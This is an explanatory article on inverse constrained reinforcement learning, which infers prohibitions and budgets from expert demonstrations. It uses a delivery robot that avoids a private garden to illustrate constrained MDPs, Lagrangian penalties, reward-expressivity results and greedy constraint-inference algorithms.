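# Learning constraints and process norms from demonstrations with inverse constrained reinforcement learning

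## What does it mean to learn a constraint rather than a reward?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use records of an expert doing a task to infer which rules the expert was following. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses the same kind of record to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. Engineers use both when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot fully specify it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway. The right gap between cars depends on speed, congestion and weather, and drivers know it from experience rather than from a formula.

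A delivery robot with two routes to a customer's door illustrates the difference between the two approaches. The short route crosses a private garden and earns a reward of 10, while the longer one keeps to the pavement and earns 9 because it takes more time. A human expert steers the robot for some weeks and always takes the pavement. Judged by the stated rewards alone, the expert is repeatedly making a mistake, so those rewards must leave something out. An IRL learner infers a penalty of more than 1 point for crossing a garden, which gives the pavement route the higher total reward. An ICRL learner instead infers that crossing gardens is forbidden, which rules out the short route whatever its reward.

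The numbers come from a shortest-path problem in the survey by Liu and colleagues. A penalty and a prohibition both explain every recorded delivery, but they can predict different behaviour on new ones. If roadworks cut the value of the pavement route to 5 points, a robot with a garden penalty of 2 will cross the garden for a net 8 points, while a robot with a prohibition will still go round.

### States, rewards and demonstrations

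The formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the robot is in a state *s*, such as a position on the map, and takes an action *a*, such as moving north. It then receives a reward r(s, a) and enters a new state, with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and actions, here one delivery from depot to door. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

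Later rewards usually count for less than early ones, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to how many steps away it is. The total for a trajectory is then Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). The robot's 10 and 9 are totals of this kind, one for each route. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected total. Inverse methods work backward from demonstrations, which are trajectories that an expert has produced.

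An IRL learner takes the demonstrations and the MDP without its reward function, and returns a reward function under which the demonstrations look optimal or close to it. In the example, it returns some set of rewards that ranks the pavement above the garden, without ever seeing the 10 and the 9. An ICRL learner is given those two rewards at the start. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) defines the ICRL task as taking the demonstrations, the MDP with its reward, and a limit on tolerable violation, and finding a cost function that would lead an optimal policy to produce the same demonstrations.

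*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates what IRL returns. It used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, to infer what the drivers were minimising. The result was a set of penalties in seconds for each mile of each type of road and for each type of turn, plus a fixed 1.4 seconds for every new stretch of road. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route covered about 79% of the distance the driver drove, against 72% for a model based on expected travel times. The penalties therefore predict route choice rather well, but they can't represent a driver's refusal to take a street however much time it would save.

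### Budgets, penalties and the price of a violation

To express a refusal, researchers use a constrained MDP. It adds a cost function c, which assigns a non-negative cost to whatever the constraint disfavours, and a budget b, the largest expected total cost that the constraint allows. (Some versions attach the cost to a whole trajectory, not to single steps.) The problem becomes:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over policies π, subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

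In words: collect as much discounted reward as possible, on average, while keeping the average discounted cost at or below the budget.

A budget of zero makes the constraint hard. Costs cannot be negative, so the only way to average zero is never to incur a cost. A positive budget makes the constraint soft. Suppose each garden crossing has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1. The best policy crosses on one delivery in ten and earns 9.1 on average. A single delivery may go over the budget, since only the average has to stay within it. Several papers also use "soft" for a penalty, which is a negative term in the reward that a large enough gain can outweigh. A soft constraint, as the term is used here, still sets a firm limit on the average cost.

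Even so, for a suitable λ, replacing the reward r with r − λc and dropping the budget will often produce the same behaviour as the constraint. This λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost that reproduces the constraint's effect in one given environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the match is exact under two conditions. One is Slater's condition, which roughly requires that some policy keep its cost strictly below the budget. The other is that the objective contains a term, such as a bonus for varied behaviour, that makes the best policy unique.

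The robot example shows why the second condition matters. At a penalty of λ = 1, both routes are worth 9, so crossing one time in ten is optimal, but so is crossing every time. Adding a standard entropy bonus (a reward for spreading choices over the options) with a weight of 1 breaks the tie, and a penalty of about 3.2 then makes the robot cross one time in ten. That penalty is specific to this street. If the pavement route were worth 8 instead of 9, keeping crossings at one in ten would take a penalty of about 4.2, even though the rule about gardens is the same.

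Much of the theory drops policies in favour of the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. A budget therefore caps the share of time the robot spends on costly ground, and the constrained MDP without an entropy bonus is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely.

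### A model of an imperfect expert

People do not optimise perfectly, and a learner needs some model of how they fall short. Most early ICRL work borrows the one that Ziebart and colleagues built for their taxi drivers. It assumes as little as possible about the expert beyond what the demonstrations require, which is where the name "maximum entropy" comes from, and it makes better trajectories exponentially more likely without ruling out worse ones. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add constraints to it:

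P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z if τ breaks no constraint, and 0 if it does

Here r(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how closely the expert optimises. The expert picks at random among the allowed trajectories when β = 0 and approaches a perfect optimiser as β grows.

With β = 1 and no constraint, such an expert would cross the garden on 73% of deliveries and take the pavement on 27%. One delivery by the pavement is therefore unsurprising, but ten in a row would have a probability of about two in a million. If gardens were prohibited, all ten would be certain to go by the pavement. The formula is exact only when actions have predictable results. A later version, maximum causal entropy, also handles random results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the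 most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### From control laws to prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry trace the inverse problem back to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked which functions a given control law optimises. Engineers still call this inverse optimal control. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the question for MDPs, but it turned out to have far too many answers. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by setting an easier goal. Their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never find the expert's reward.

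Constraints were a side issue in this line of work until the late 2010s. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) made them the main subject. It reasons that if the expert is close to optimal but passed up a trajectory that would have scored noticeably better on the task, that trajectory must break a rule the learner does not know yet. The garden route is such a trajectory. Scobee and Sastry made the idea probabilistic in 2019, ranking candidate constraints by how much more likely each one makes the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2020, replaced the list of candidates with a neural network so that the method could handle continuous movement, and named the problem ICRL.

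Chou and colleagues gave three reasons to learn constraints separately rather than rely on existing IRL methods, all of which they illustrate with or apply to safety-critical machines such as a self-driving car. First, the car must avoid collisions outright, not just be penalized for them. Second, people can inspect an explicit unsafe region more easily than a reward function with the danger mixed into it. Third, a constraint can hold across tasks, since a car should keep clear of an accident scene wherever it is going. Scobee and Sastry added that a simple reward and a few prohibitions often describe behaviour more briefly than one elaborate reward.

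Anwar and colleagues were more concerned with what people leave unsaid. Someone who tells a human driver to hurry assumes the driver will not endanger passers-by, but a machine given the same instruction may not know to avoid this. In their example, there is a lion on the lower of two bridges, but the simulator does not include it. An agent trained in the simulator takes the shorter route over the lower bridge, while the expert, who knows about the lion, uses the upper one.

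These are motives rather than findings, and some are stronger than others. A large enough penalty would also keep a car out of collisions on any one task, so the case against penalties rests mainly on the claim about transfer to other tasks, which experiments can test.

Scobee and Sastry, who founded the approach, also define a constraint more broadly than an everyday rule. Their definition covers anything the general model permits but the real system rules out. In their example, a generic model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², but the law on a particular road limits speed to 100 km/h and the engine of a particular car limits acceleration to 4 m/s². Both limits count as constraints, and the method does not distinguish between them. Nor would it distinguish a high fence around the garden from a norm against trespassing, because both would produce the same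 record of deliveries.

### Why the goal comes as given

Nearly all of this work gives the learner the nominal reward, which is the known reward for the task and does not include the constraint. The main reason is that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues note, and fixing the reward removes one of the two unknowns. Chou and colleagues point out that if the learner treats the constraint as one more penalty, it cannot tell whether the expert swerved to avoid the penalty or because swerving helped with the task.

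Anwar and colleagues argue that the assumption is also realistic, because most specifications have the form "do this task while not doing these other things" and the first half is usually easy to write down. For example, a delivery company can say what a fast delivery is worth much more easily than it can list every place where a robot should not drive.

The reward can also be learned from demonstrations instead of specified by a designer. Scobee and Sastry first ran IRL on people walking across an empty floor, which gave them a nominal reward based on distance. They then placed an obstacle on the floor, recorded 16 volunteers walking to the same goal, and used their method to infer the added constraints. It found the obstacle in the middle, along with three spurious constraints elsewhere. This approach works when someone can observe the expert both with and without the constraint, which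 is easy with an obstacle but much harder with a social norm that is always in effect.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still defines the problem as recovering the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. Assuming that the reward is known is risky because the specified reward may be incomplete. Suppose the expert avoids the garden because mud clogs the robot's wheels, which the nominal reward doesn't account for. An ICRL learner can explain this behaviour only as a constraint, so it will infer that entering the garden is prohibited.

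### Neighbouring methods

The most direct way to learn from an expert is to copy the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning does this by training a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. It doesn't require a model of what the expert wants or avoids, but its errors accumulate, because one wrong move takes the robot to a state the expert never visited, where its next prediction is worse. A copied policy also transfers badly. The instruction "turn left at the blue gate" doesn't help on a street without a blue gate, but the constraint "keep off private gardens" still applies there.

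Constrained IRL has a similar name to ICRL but does nearly the reverse, inferring the reward from demonstrations when the constraints are known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study this problem, with the cost functions and budgets given. If such a learner is told that gardens are off limits, it learns nothing about the value of speed from the robot's deliveries, because the pavement was the only route left.

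| Method | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations | A policy |
| IRL | Demonstrations, MDP without reward | A reward function |
| Constrained IRL | Demonstrations, MDP without reward, constraints | A reward function |
| ICRL | Demonstrations, MDP with nominal reward, budget | A constraint |

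## How can a norm be written as a constraint, and could a reward say the same?

An ICRL learner can infer only the kinds of constraint that its designer lets it represent. The norm "keep off private gardens", for example, can be written as a ban, a quota or a ranking of policies, and a robot that follows one version perfectly may break another. Most of these versions build on the constrained MDP, which researchers usually credit to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

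### Bans on states, actions and features

The simplest way to write a norm as a constraint is to list things never to do. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) sort such bans by target in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*. An action constraint rules out an act wherever it happens, as in "never sound the horn". An occupancy constraint rules out a state, such as being in the garden at number 12. A feature constraint rules out any step with a certain property, as in "don't drive over anything planted". Feature constraints can also express the other two kinds, since a designer can include states and actions among the features.

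Each kind of constraint has gaps. A ban on entering the garden at number 12 doesn't protect a garden planted last week at number 14, and a ban on using the horn prevents the robot from sounding it to warn a child who steps behind it. A ban on entering planted ground protects both gardens, but only if the robot's description of the world includes a feature for plants. If it records only whether ground is hard or soft, the designer must either ban all soft ground, including sandpits, or leave the gardens unprotected.

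When actions have predictable results, a designer can ban a state by deleting the actions that lead into it. A ban is harder to interpret when results are partly random. In Glazier and colleagues' test grid, every action has a 10% chance of failing and producing a random move. Any route beside a forbidden cell carries some risk of entering it, so a hard constraint rules out the neighbouring cells as well. If every route carries some risk, no policy satisfies the constraint. Most people who ask others to keep out of a garden mean only that nobody should go in on purpose. A designer can come closer to that by applying the constraint to steering towards the garden instead of to being in it.

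Glazier and colleagues are mainly interested in norms that people override for good reason, such as a speed limit in an emergency, so their soft constraints are penalties. In their grid, a straight move subtracts 4 points and a violation subtracts 50. Ignoring chance and discounting, an agent with these rewards will make twelve extra straight moves (48 points) to avoid one violation, but not thirteen (52 points). This kind of tradeoff is reasonable for a speed limit but would be dangerous for a rule against running people over.

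### Limits on the average and on the odds

A budget on expected total cost also permits violations, but it limits them instead of penalizing each one in the reward. The delivery robot's average reward is 9 + p when it crosses the garden on a share p of trips, so the best policy under a budget of 0.1 is to cross on 10% of trips, the most allowed. Occasional crossings therefore don't mean the robot was badly trained.

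This form suits norms about totals, such as a cap on noise or on wear to a lawn that can stand a few walkers a day. It suits trespass badly, because a low average doesn't help the householder whose flower bed has been driven over. The budget also leaves the robot free to choose where the violations fall. Suppose half of its trips go to a second customer, and crossing that customer's garden saves 5 points instead of 1. The best policy then uses the entire allowance on the second garden, crossing it on 20% of the trips there, and never crosses the first.

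A soft constraint can also differ from the norm in how it treats severity and timing. Liu and colleagues point out that it permits acts whose cost is far above the budget as long as they are rare. With a budget of 0.1, it allows an accident with a cost of 100 once in a thousand trips. The usual definition also discounts costs along with rewards, so a late violation counts for less than an early one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crossing at step 100 has about 37% of the weight of a crossing at the start.

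A designer can instead limit the probability of any violation:

P( Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) > 0 ) ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest acceptable chance that a trip includes a violation. If a trip can cross only one garden, at a cost of 1, this limit is the same as an expected-cost budget of δ (ignoring discounting). The two differ when a trip can include several violations. A shortcut through ten gardens, taken on 10% of trips, has an expected cost of 1, which is ten times a budget of 0.1. But the chance of any violation is 10%, so a probability limit of 0.1 allows it. The probability limit suits norms where the first breach does nearly all the harm, such as keeping a secret or not waking a baby. Its weakness is that once a robot has broken the norm on a trip, the limit gives it no reason to avoid further violations on that trip.

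*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) covers two refinements of this idea from finance. A value-at-risk constraint limits the chance that the total cost exceeds a chosen threshold, which need not be zero. A conditional value-at-risk constraint limits the average cost over a chosen percentage of the worst trips. For the worst 10% of trips, that average is 1 with the one-garden shortcut and 10 with the ten-garden shortcut, so this constraint does account for the pile-up.

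### Costs on whole trips and strict priorities

A sum of step-by-step costs doesn't capture norms about how steps combine, such as "Don't pass the same house twice in one night" or any rule that treats repeat offences as disproportionately bad. For these norms, a designer can assign one cost to the completed trajectory. Liu and colleagues note that a neural network such as a Transformer can predict this cost without breaking it down into steps. But a policy based only on the robot's current position has no record of whether the robot has already passed the house. A positive budget also limits only the average trajectory cost, so it still allows some bad trips.

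A strict priority ranks policies by how well they respect the norm and uses the reward only to break ties. It differs from a hard constraint when every option breaks the norm. If a flood closes the pavement and every remaining route crosses someone's garden, a hard constraint with a budget of zero leaves the robot with no permitted policy, while a strict priority selects the route with the fewest crossings.

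A strict priority permits only the violations the robot can't avoid, but the robot must give up any amount of its other goals to prevent the rest. If the pavement route carries a one-in-a-million risk of skidding into a flower bed, the robot would have to stay in the depot forever, because that slightly lowers the risk. Few people treat norms about gardens this strictly, though some do treat norms about killing this way.

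### Can a penalty replace a ban?

Reinforcement learning traditionally relies on the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If it is true, every form of norm above can be written as a reward, and learning constraints separately is at most a convenience.

A ban can often be written as a penalty in the reward, and one penalty can cover many environments. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. From any point onward, the robot can then collect at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If its actions have predictable results and it always has some way to continue without a violation, a penalty above 100 ensures that it always does worse by violating the ban. With a smaller penalty, whether it does worse depends on where it is. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*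 (2022) warns that too small a multiplier may leave violations attractive, and gives a condition on the multiplier's size for each state.

The equivalence fails when outcomes are random. If a path along the hedge saves 1 point but leads the robot into the garden once in a thousand trips, a hard constraint rules it out, but a penalty does so only if it exceeds 1,000 points. If the robot strays once in a million trips, the penalty must exceed a million, so no finite penalty is large enough for every case. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recovers the hard constraint by making the penalty infinite. But an infinite penalty is hardly a reward in the ordinary sense, because all policies with any risk of violation have the same value, minus infinity.

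### What a budget is worth

For a budget, the standard route to a reward is Lagrangian duality, which replaces the limit with a price. In the two-route example, the Lagrangian is the average reward minus a price λ on whatever the robot spends above its budget:

L(p, λ) = 9 + p − λ(p − 0.1)

For each λ, the robot picks the p that maximizes L. If λ is below 1, it always crosses, and L equals 10 − 0.9λ. If λ is above 1, it never crosses, and L equals 9 + 0.1λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this maximum lowest. The solution is λ = 1, where L is 9.1, the same as the most the robot could earn under the budget. Liu and colleagues note that the two values match in general for constrained MDPs. λ also measures how much the best average reward rises as the budget grows. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 raises that average from 9.1 to 9.2, or 1 point per unit of cost.

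The values match, but the behaviour can differ because the two routes tie at λ = 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an even smaller example, with one state and two actions worth 0 and 1, where a constraint limits the better action to three quarters of the time. The right multiplier is again 1, which makes both actions worth 0, so a policy that always takes the restricted action scores as well as one that obeys the limit.

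No reward function can make crossing the garden on exactly 10% of trips the single best policy. Any reward function gives a trip through the garden some total G and a trip along the pavement some total H, so a robot that crosses the garden on a share p of trips averages pG + (1 − p)H per trip. This is a straight line in p, so it can be highest at p = 0.1 only if it is flat. In that case G = H, and every other value of p is equally good.

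An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but in a constrained MDP the optimal policy may have to choose some actions at random, with set probabilities. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Altman with the result that it is enough for these probabilities to depend on the current state alone.

### How a regulariser restores the match

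The entropy bonus that breaks this tie is a regulariser, an extra term in the objective that favours some ways of behaving over others regardless of reward. Proposition 3.4 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extends the result to every strictly convex regulariser, meaning one that gives the objective a single peak when subtracted from it. The proposition shows that the reward r − λ* c, where λ* is the optimal multiplier, reproduces the constraint. Given Slater's condition, standard duality guarantees that the constrained solution maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. Strict convexity guarantees that the Lagrangian has only one maximiser, so the unconstrained problem has no other solution.

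In the two-route example the bonus turns the straight line into a curve. Write Δ for what the robot gains by crossing, b for the budget and w for the weight of the entropy bonus. Setting the peak of the curve at p = b gives

λ* = Δ + w ln((1 − b)/b)

or zero if this number is negative, because then the robot would stay within the budget anyway. With Δ = 1, b = 0.1 and w = 1, this gives the earlier figure of about 3.2. Reducing the weight of the bonus to 0.1 lowers it to 1.2, and as the weight approaches zero the multiplier returns to 1 and the tie reappears. Tightening the budget has the opposite effect. At b = 0.01 and w = 1 the multiplier is 5.6, and it grows without limit as b approaches zero. A hard constraint therefore falls outside the proposition.

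The formula also explains why the required penalty changes with the environment, since it depends on Δ, which varies from street to street even when the norm's budget stays the same. The figures below, for a budget of 0.1 and a bonus of weight 1, show what happens if the robot keeps the penalty of 3.2 when the pavement route becomes more or less valuable.

| Value of the pavement route | Penalty needed for 10% crossings | Crossings if the penalty stays at 3.2 |
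|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4% |
| 9 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 8 | 4.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 86% |

Algorithms for constrained problems handle this by adjusting the multiplier. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies teams of agents under shared constraints, analyses a typical rule. After each episode, the algorithm raises the multiplier in proportion to how far the agents exceeded the limit, lowers it if they stayed below, and never lets it fall below zero. The objective is equivalent to an ordinary reward only while the multipliers stay fixed. A robot that moves to a new street can therefore keep the same limit, but it has to find the multiplier again.

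### What the expressivity theorems prove

Proposition 3.4 matches one best policy in one environment. Two groups have asked more broadly which tasks a reward can express, and both consider only Markov rewards, which depend on just the current step.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, the paper proves that some tasks in some environments have no matching reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no reward makes all four better than every other policy.

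Another of their examples, adapted here to deliveries, has a robot that travels along one side of a street on the way out and one side on the way back. The residents want it to use a different side each way, so that everyone shares the noise. It may go out on the left and return on the right, or the reverse. Each policy's total reward is the reward for the way out plus the reward for the way back. The two acceptable policies together contain each of the four choices once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, which use the same side both ways, so both pairs have the same combined reward. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones must be optimal too.

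Such cases aren't rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in environments with a few states and actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

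*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that one of their counterexamples involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Nobody needs a reward to separate those policies, so this counterexample is less worrying than the others. Their results also apply only to policies without randomness, so they don't cover the robot that crosses on 10% of trips.

Several constraints can express some norms that a single reward cannot. Shuwa Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that a list of rewards, each with its own threshold, can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the shared street, two budgets are enough: at most one journey per day on the left and at most one on the right. But if the robot may randomise, the earlier problem with averages returns. A robot that tosses a coin to choose a side for each journey also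 averages one journey per day on each side, and on half of all days it disturbs the same residents twice.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, define a task as a ranking of all policies, including randomised ones. They prove that a single reward can express a ranking built from several rewards only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them. (Harsanyi's 1955 theorem in welfare economics has the same structure, with people in place of rewards.) Maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another does not produce such a ranking, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

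For example, suppose the two-route robot has a budget of 0.1. Crossing on 10% of trips is better than never crossing, because it earns more within the limit, but crossing on 20% is worse than never crossing, because it breaks the limit. A reward cannot produce this ranking, because expected reward changes linearly with the share of trips that cross.

A fixed penalty cannot reproduce a strict priority either, for a related reason. Suppose there is also a longer pavement route worth 7. One robot always takes it. Another crosses the garden on a small share p of trips and otherwise takes the route worth 9. Under a strict priority, the first robot is better however small p is. A penalty ranks them the same way only if it exceeds 1 + 2/p, which is 21 when p is 0.1 and 2,001 when p is 0.001, so no single penalty is large enough for every p.

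How much these results matter depends on what it means for a reward to match a norm. If the two need only share a best policy, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a reward can express any deterministic, memoryless policy, and a penalty above 1 is enough for the strict priority in the example. They prefer the stricter test, that the reward rank all policies as the norm does, because learners in complicated environments rarely find the best policy and the reward has to steer them correctly among imperfect ones. That is a fair point, but a plain constrained MDP doesn't rank violators against each other. Skalse and Abate had to add that ranking, so some of what a reward fails to reproduce was never part of the norm. This objection doesn't apply to the budget example, because the norm itself ranks 20% crossings below none.

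Skalse and Abate also identify a kind of norm that is hard to express as either a cost or a reward. "Always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, not what it actually does. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But a new environment needs a new list, and they prove that no ordinary reward captures such a task in all environments. A fixed cost function on states and actions has the same weakness. People hold many norms of this type, such as leaving room for an ambulance to pass even if none comes.

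### Adding memory to the state

The usual reply to these theorems is that they hold the state fixed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* stresses that the negative results of Abel and colleagues concern rewards defined on the environment's own states. If the shared-street robot's state also records which side it used on the way out, a reward of 1 for returning on the other side expresses the norm perfectly. Similarly, to make two trespasses in one trip four times as bad as one, the designer adds a count of earlier trespasses to the state and sets a penalty of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Some moral philosophers rewrite duties as goals in a similar way.

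Memory can also keep the robot within its budget. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) solve a constrained problem whose optimal policy no weighted sum of rewards can produce, by making the multiplier part of the state. For the delivery robot, the multiplier sets the penalty for crossing and changes after every trip. Suppose the robot crosses whenever the multiplier is 1 or less. A crossing overshoots the allowance of 0.1 by 0.9, so the multiplier rises by 0.9, and each pavement trip lowers it by 0.1. After nine pavement trips the multiplier is back at 1 and the robot crosses again, so it crosses on one trip in ten.

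*Saute RL* (2022) objects that this construction is needlessly complicated, and that it isn't clear whether the trained policy satisfies the constraint with certainty. Its own method also adds to the state, but aims to satisfy the constraint with probability one. For the robot, this could mean allowing one crossing per ten trips, recording whether the robot has used it, and heavily penalizing a second. The best policy then crosses once in every ten trips and earns 9.1 on average, and an ordinary reward is enough to produce it. This changes the norm slightly, because the original budget limited only an average, while the new limit holds in every block of ten trips, which most people would probably consider an improvement.

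*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to hard, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk constraints. With an enlarged state, a different choice of penalty reproduces each one. So the claim that a reward cannot express a norm nearly always depends on how the state is described.

The theorems still matter because recording the past can greatly increase the number of states. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history partly because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With four possible directions, a record of the last ten moves turns each position on the map into about a million states. A short tally avoids this growth, but the designer has to either know beforehand which part of the past the norm depends on or write the norm in a temporal or deontic logic (formal languages for order in time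 and for obligation), from which software can work out what to record.

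## How is a prohibition inferred from what an expert does not do?

The simplest norm to infer is a list of things never to do. Records of an expert at work show only what the expert did, so the learner has to work out which absences indicate a ban. The delivery expert has never crossed the garden, but has also never circled the town hall three times. Scobee and Sastry distinguish these cases by asking how often an expert with no extra rule would have done each thing. If such an expert would often have done something that never appears in the records, a ban is a good explanation.

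### The likelihood of a set of deliveries

The calculation starts from the maximum-entropy expert, who picks each allowed trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Let C be a candidate set of forbidden items, each of them a state, an action or a feature. If none of the N recorded trajectories touches anything in C, their joint probability is

P(D | C) = ∏ exp(r(τ)) / Z(C)ᴺ

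Here D is the set of demonstrations, the product runs over all of them, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over every trajectory that C allows. If any demonstration violates C, the probability is zero.

Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate sets as equally plausible in advance, so by Bayes' rule the most probable set is the one with the highest likelihood. The learner knows the rewards and can't change what the expert did, which fixes the numerator. Only Z(C) can vary, and the way to shrink it is to forbid trajectories with high rewards. These are also the trajectories that an unconstrained expert would take most often. Write m(C) for the share of such an expert's trips that C rules out. Then

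P(D | C) = P(D | no ban) / (1 − m(C))ᴺ

so the best candidate removes as much probability as possible without touching a single demonstration.

In the two-route example, an unconstrained expert would go through the garden on 73% of trips. Forbidding the garden therefore raises the probability of five pavement trips in a row from about 0.0014 to 1.

### Bans on things nobody is tempted to do

If there is also a third route, through a muddy underpass and worth only 2 points, an unconstrained expert would use it on about one trip in 4,000. Forbidding the underpass alone raises the probability of the five pavement trips from 0.001405 to 0.001407, while forbidding the garden alone raises it to 0.995. The learner therefore forbids only the garden.

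The town may in fact have a strict rule against driving through the underpass, perhaps because people sleep there. But a rule barely changes behaviour when it prohibits something nobody is tempted to do, so an expert who respects this one and an expert who has never heard of it will make almost the same deliveries. If gardens were off limits, the second expert would use the underpass about nine times in 10,000 trips, and only because the model assumes that people occasionally do pointless things.

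Avoiding an action is evidence of a prohibition when the nominal reward favours that action, even if the expert has no desire to take it. No delivery driver wants to hit a pedestrian, but if one is standing on the fastest route to the customer, the nominal reward favours driving straight on. The driver's swerve is therefore good evidence of a prohibition. The same driver's behaviour on an empty street gives no evidence about whether hitting pedestrians is prohibited.

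Liu and colleagues give the example of a grid in which barriers across the top, middle or bottom row are all compatible with an expert's path. The middle barrier explains the expert's detour. The other two hardly affect the expert's behaviour, so Liu and colleagues treat them as less significant. This is reasonable as long as the rewards stay the same. If a new road made the underpass route worth 12 points, a robot that had learned only the garden ban would start using the underpass.

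### Why the learner doesn't forbid everything unseen

Adding a prohibition that the demonstrations never violate either raises their likelihood or leaves it unchanged. The set of prohibitions that makes the demonstrations most likely therefore forbids everything the expert didn't do. For example, if a delivery robot learned from five demonstrations along one street, this set would ban every other street in town, and the robot could never deliver to customers there.

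Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to prevent this, including restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints and subtracting a penalty for the size of the set. Liu and colleagues write the penalised version as maximising log m(C) − α|C|, where |C| is the number of bans and α is the weight on size. With the three routes, the garden ban alone scores better than both bans together if α is above 0.0004. But each extra state, action or feature doubles the number of sets to compare. A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves and two special features has 91 single bans and more than 10²⁷ combinations.

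Scobee and Sastry therefore add bans one at a time, as follows:

1. Predict how a maximum-entropy expert would behave under the bans chosen so far.
2. For each remaining candidate, a ban on a single state, action or feature, calculate the share of predicted trips that would touch it. Discard any candidate that a demonstration touches.
3. Pick the candidate with the largest share.
4. Check how much closer the ban brings the predictions to the demonstrations. If the improvement is no greater than a set threshold, drop the ban and stop. Otherwise keep it and start again.

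In the second step, a trip that loops through the same cell five times should count once, because banning that cell would remove only one trip. The standard maximum-entropy algorithm counts every visit to a state, so Scobee and Sastry's version tracks which items a trip has already touched and counts only the first contact with each.

For the fourth step, Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The raw likelihood would be harder to use because it falls with every extra demonstration, even when the model fits each one equally well. If a ban removes a share m of the trips predicted so far, the divergence falls by −ln(1 − m). They set the threshold at 0.1, so a ban is kept only if it removes more than about 9.5% of predicted trips. The garden ban lowers the divergence by 1.31 and is kept, while the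 underpass ban lowers it by 0.0009 and is rejected. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this formula, so the underpass ban would still be rejected after a million deliveries without a single trip through the underpass.

The analyst has to choose β, which sets how closely the expert follows the rewards, and this choice can change which bans the algorithm infers from the same deliveries. Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their formulas by assuming that the scale of the rewards already reflects it. The figures above use β = 1. At β = 0.1, the modeled expert follows the rewards much less closely and, once the garden is off limits, would take the underpass on a third of trips. The algorithm would then ban the underpass as well as the garden.

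Picking bans one at a time can miss the best combination. Suppose ban A would remove 50% of predicted trips, while bans B and C would remove 40% each, with no trips in common. B would also remove half of the trips that A removes, and C would remove the other half. The algorithm picks A first, and adding B or C then removes only 15 percentage points more, for a total of 65%. B and C together would have removed 80%.

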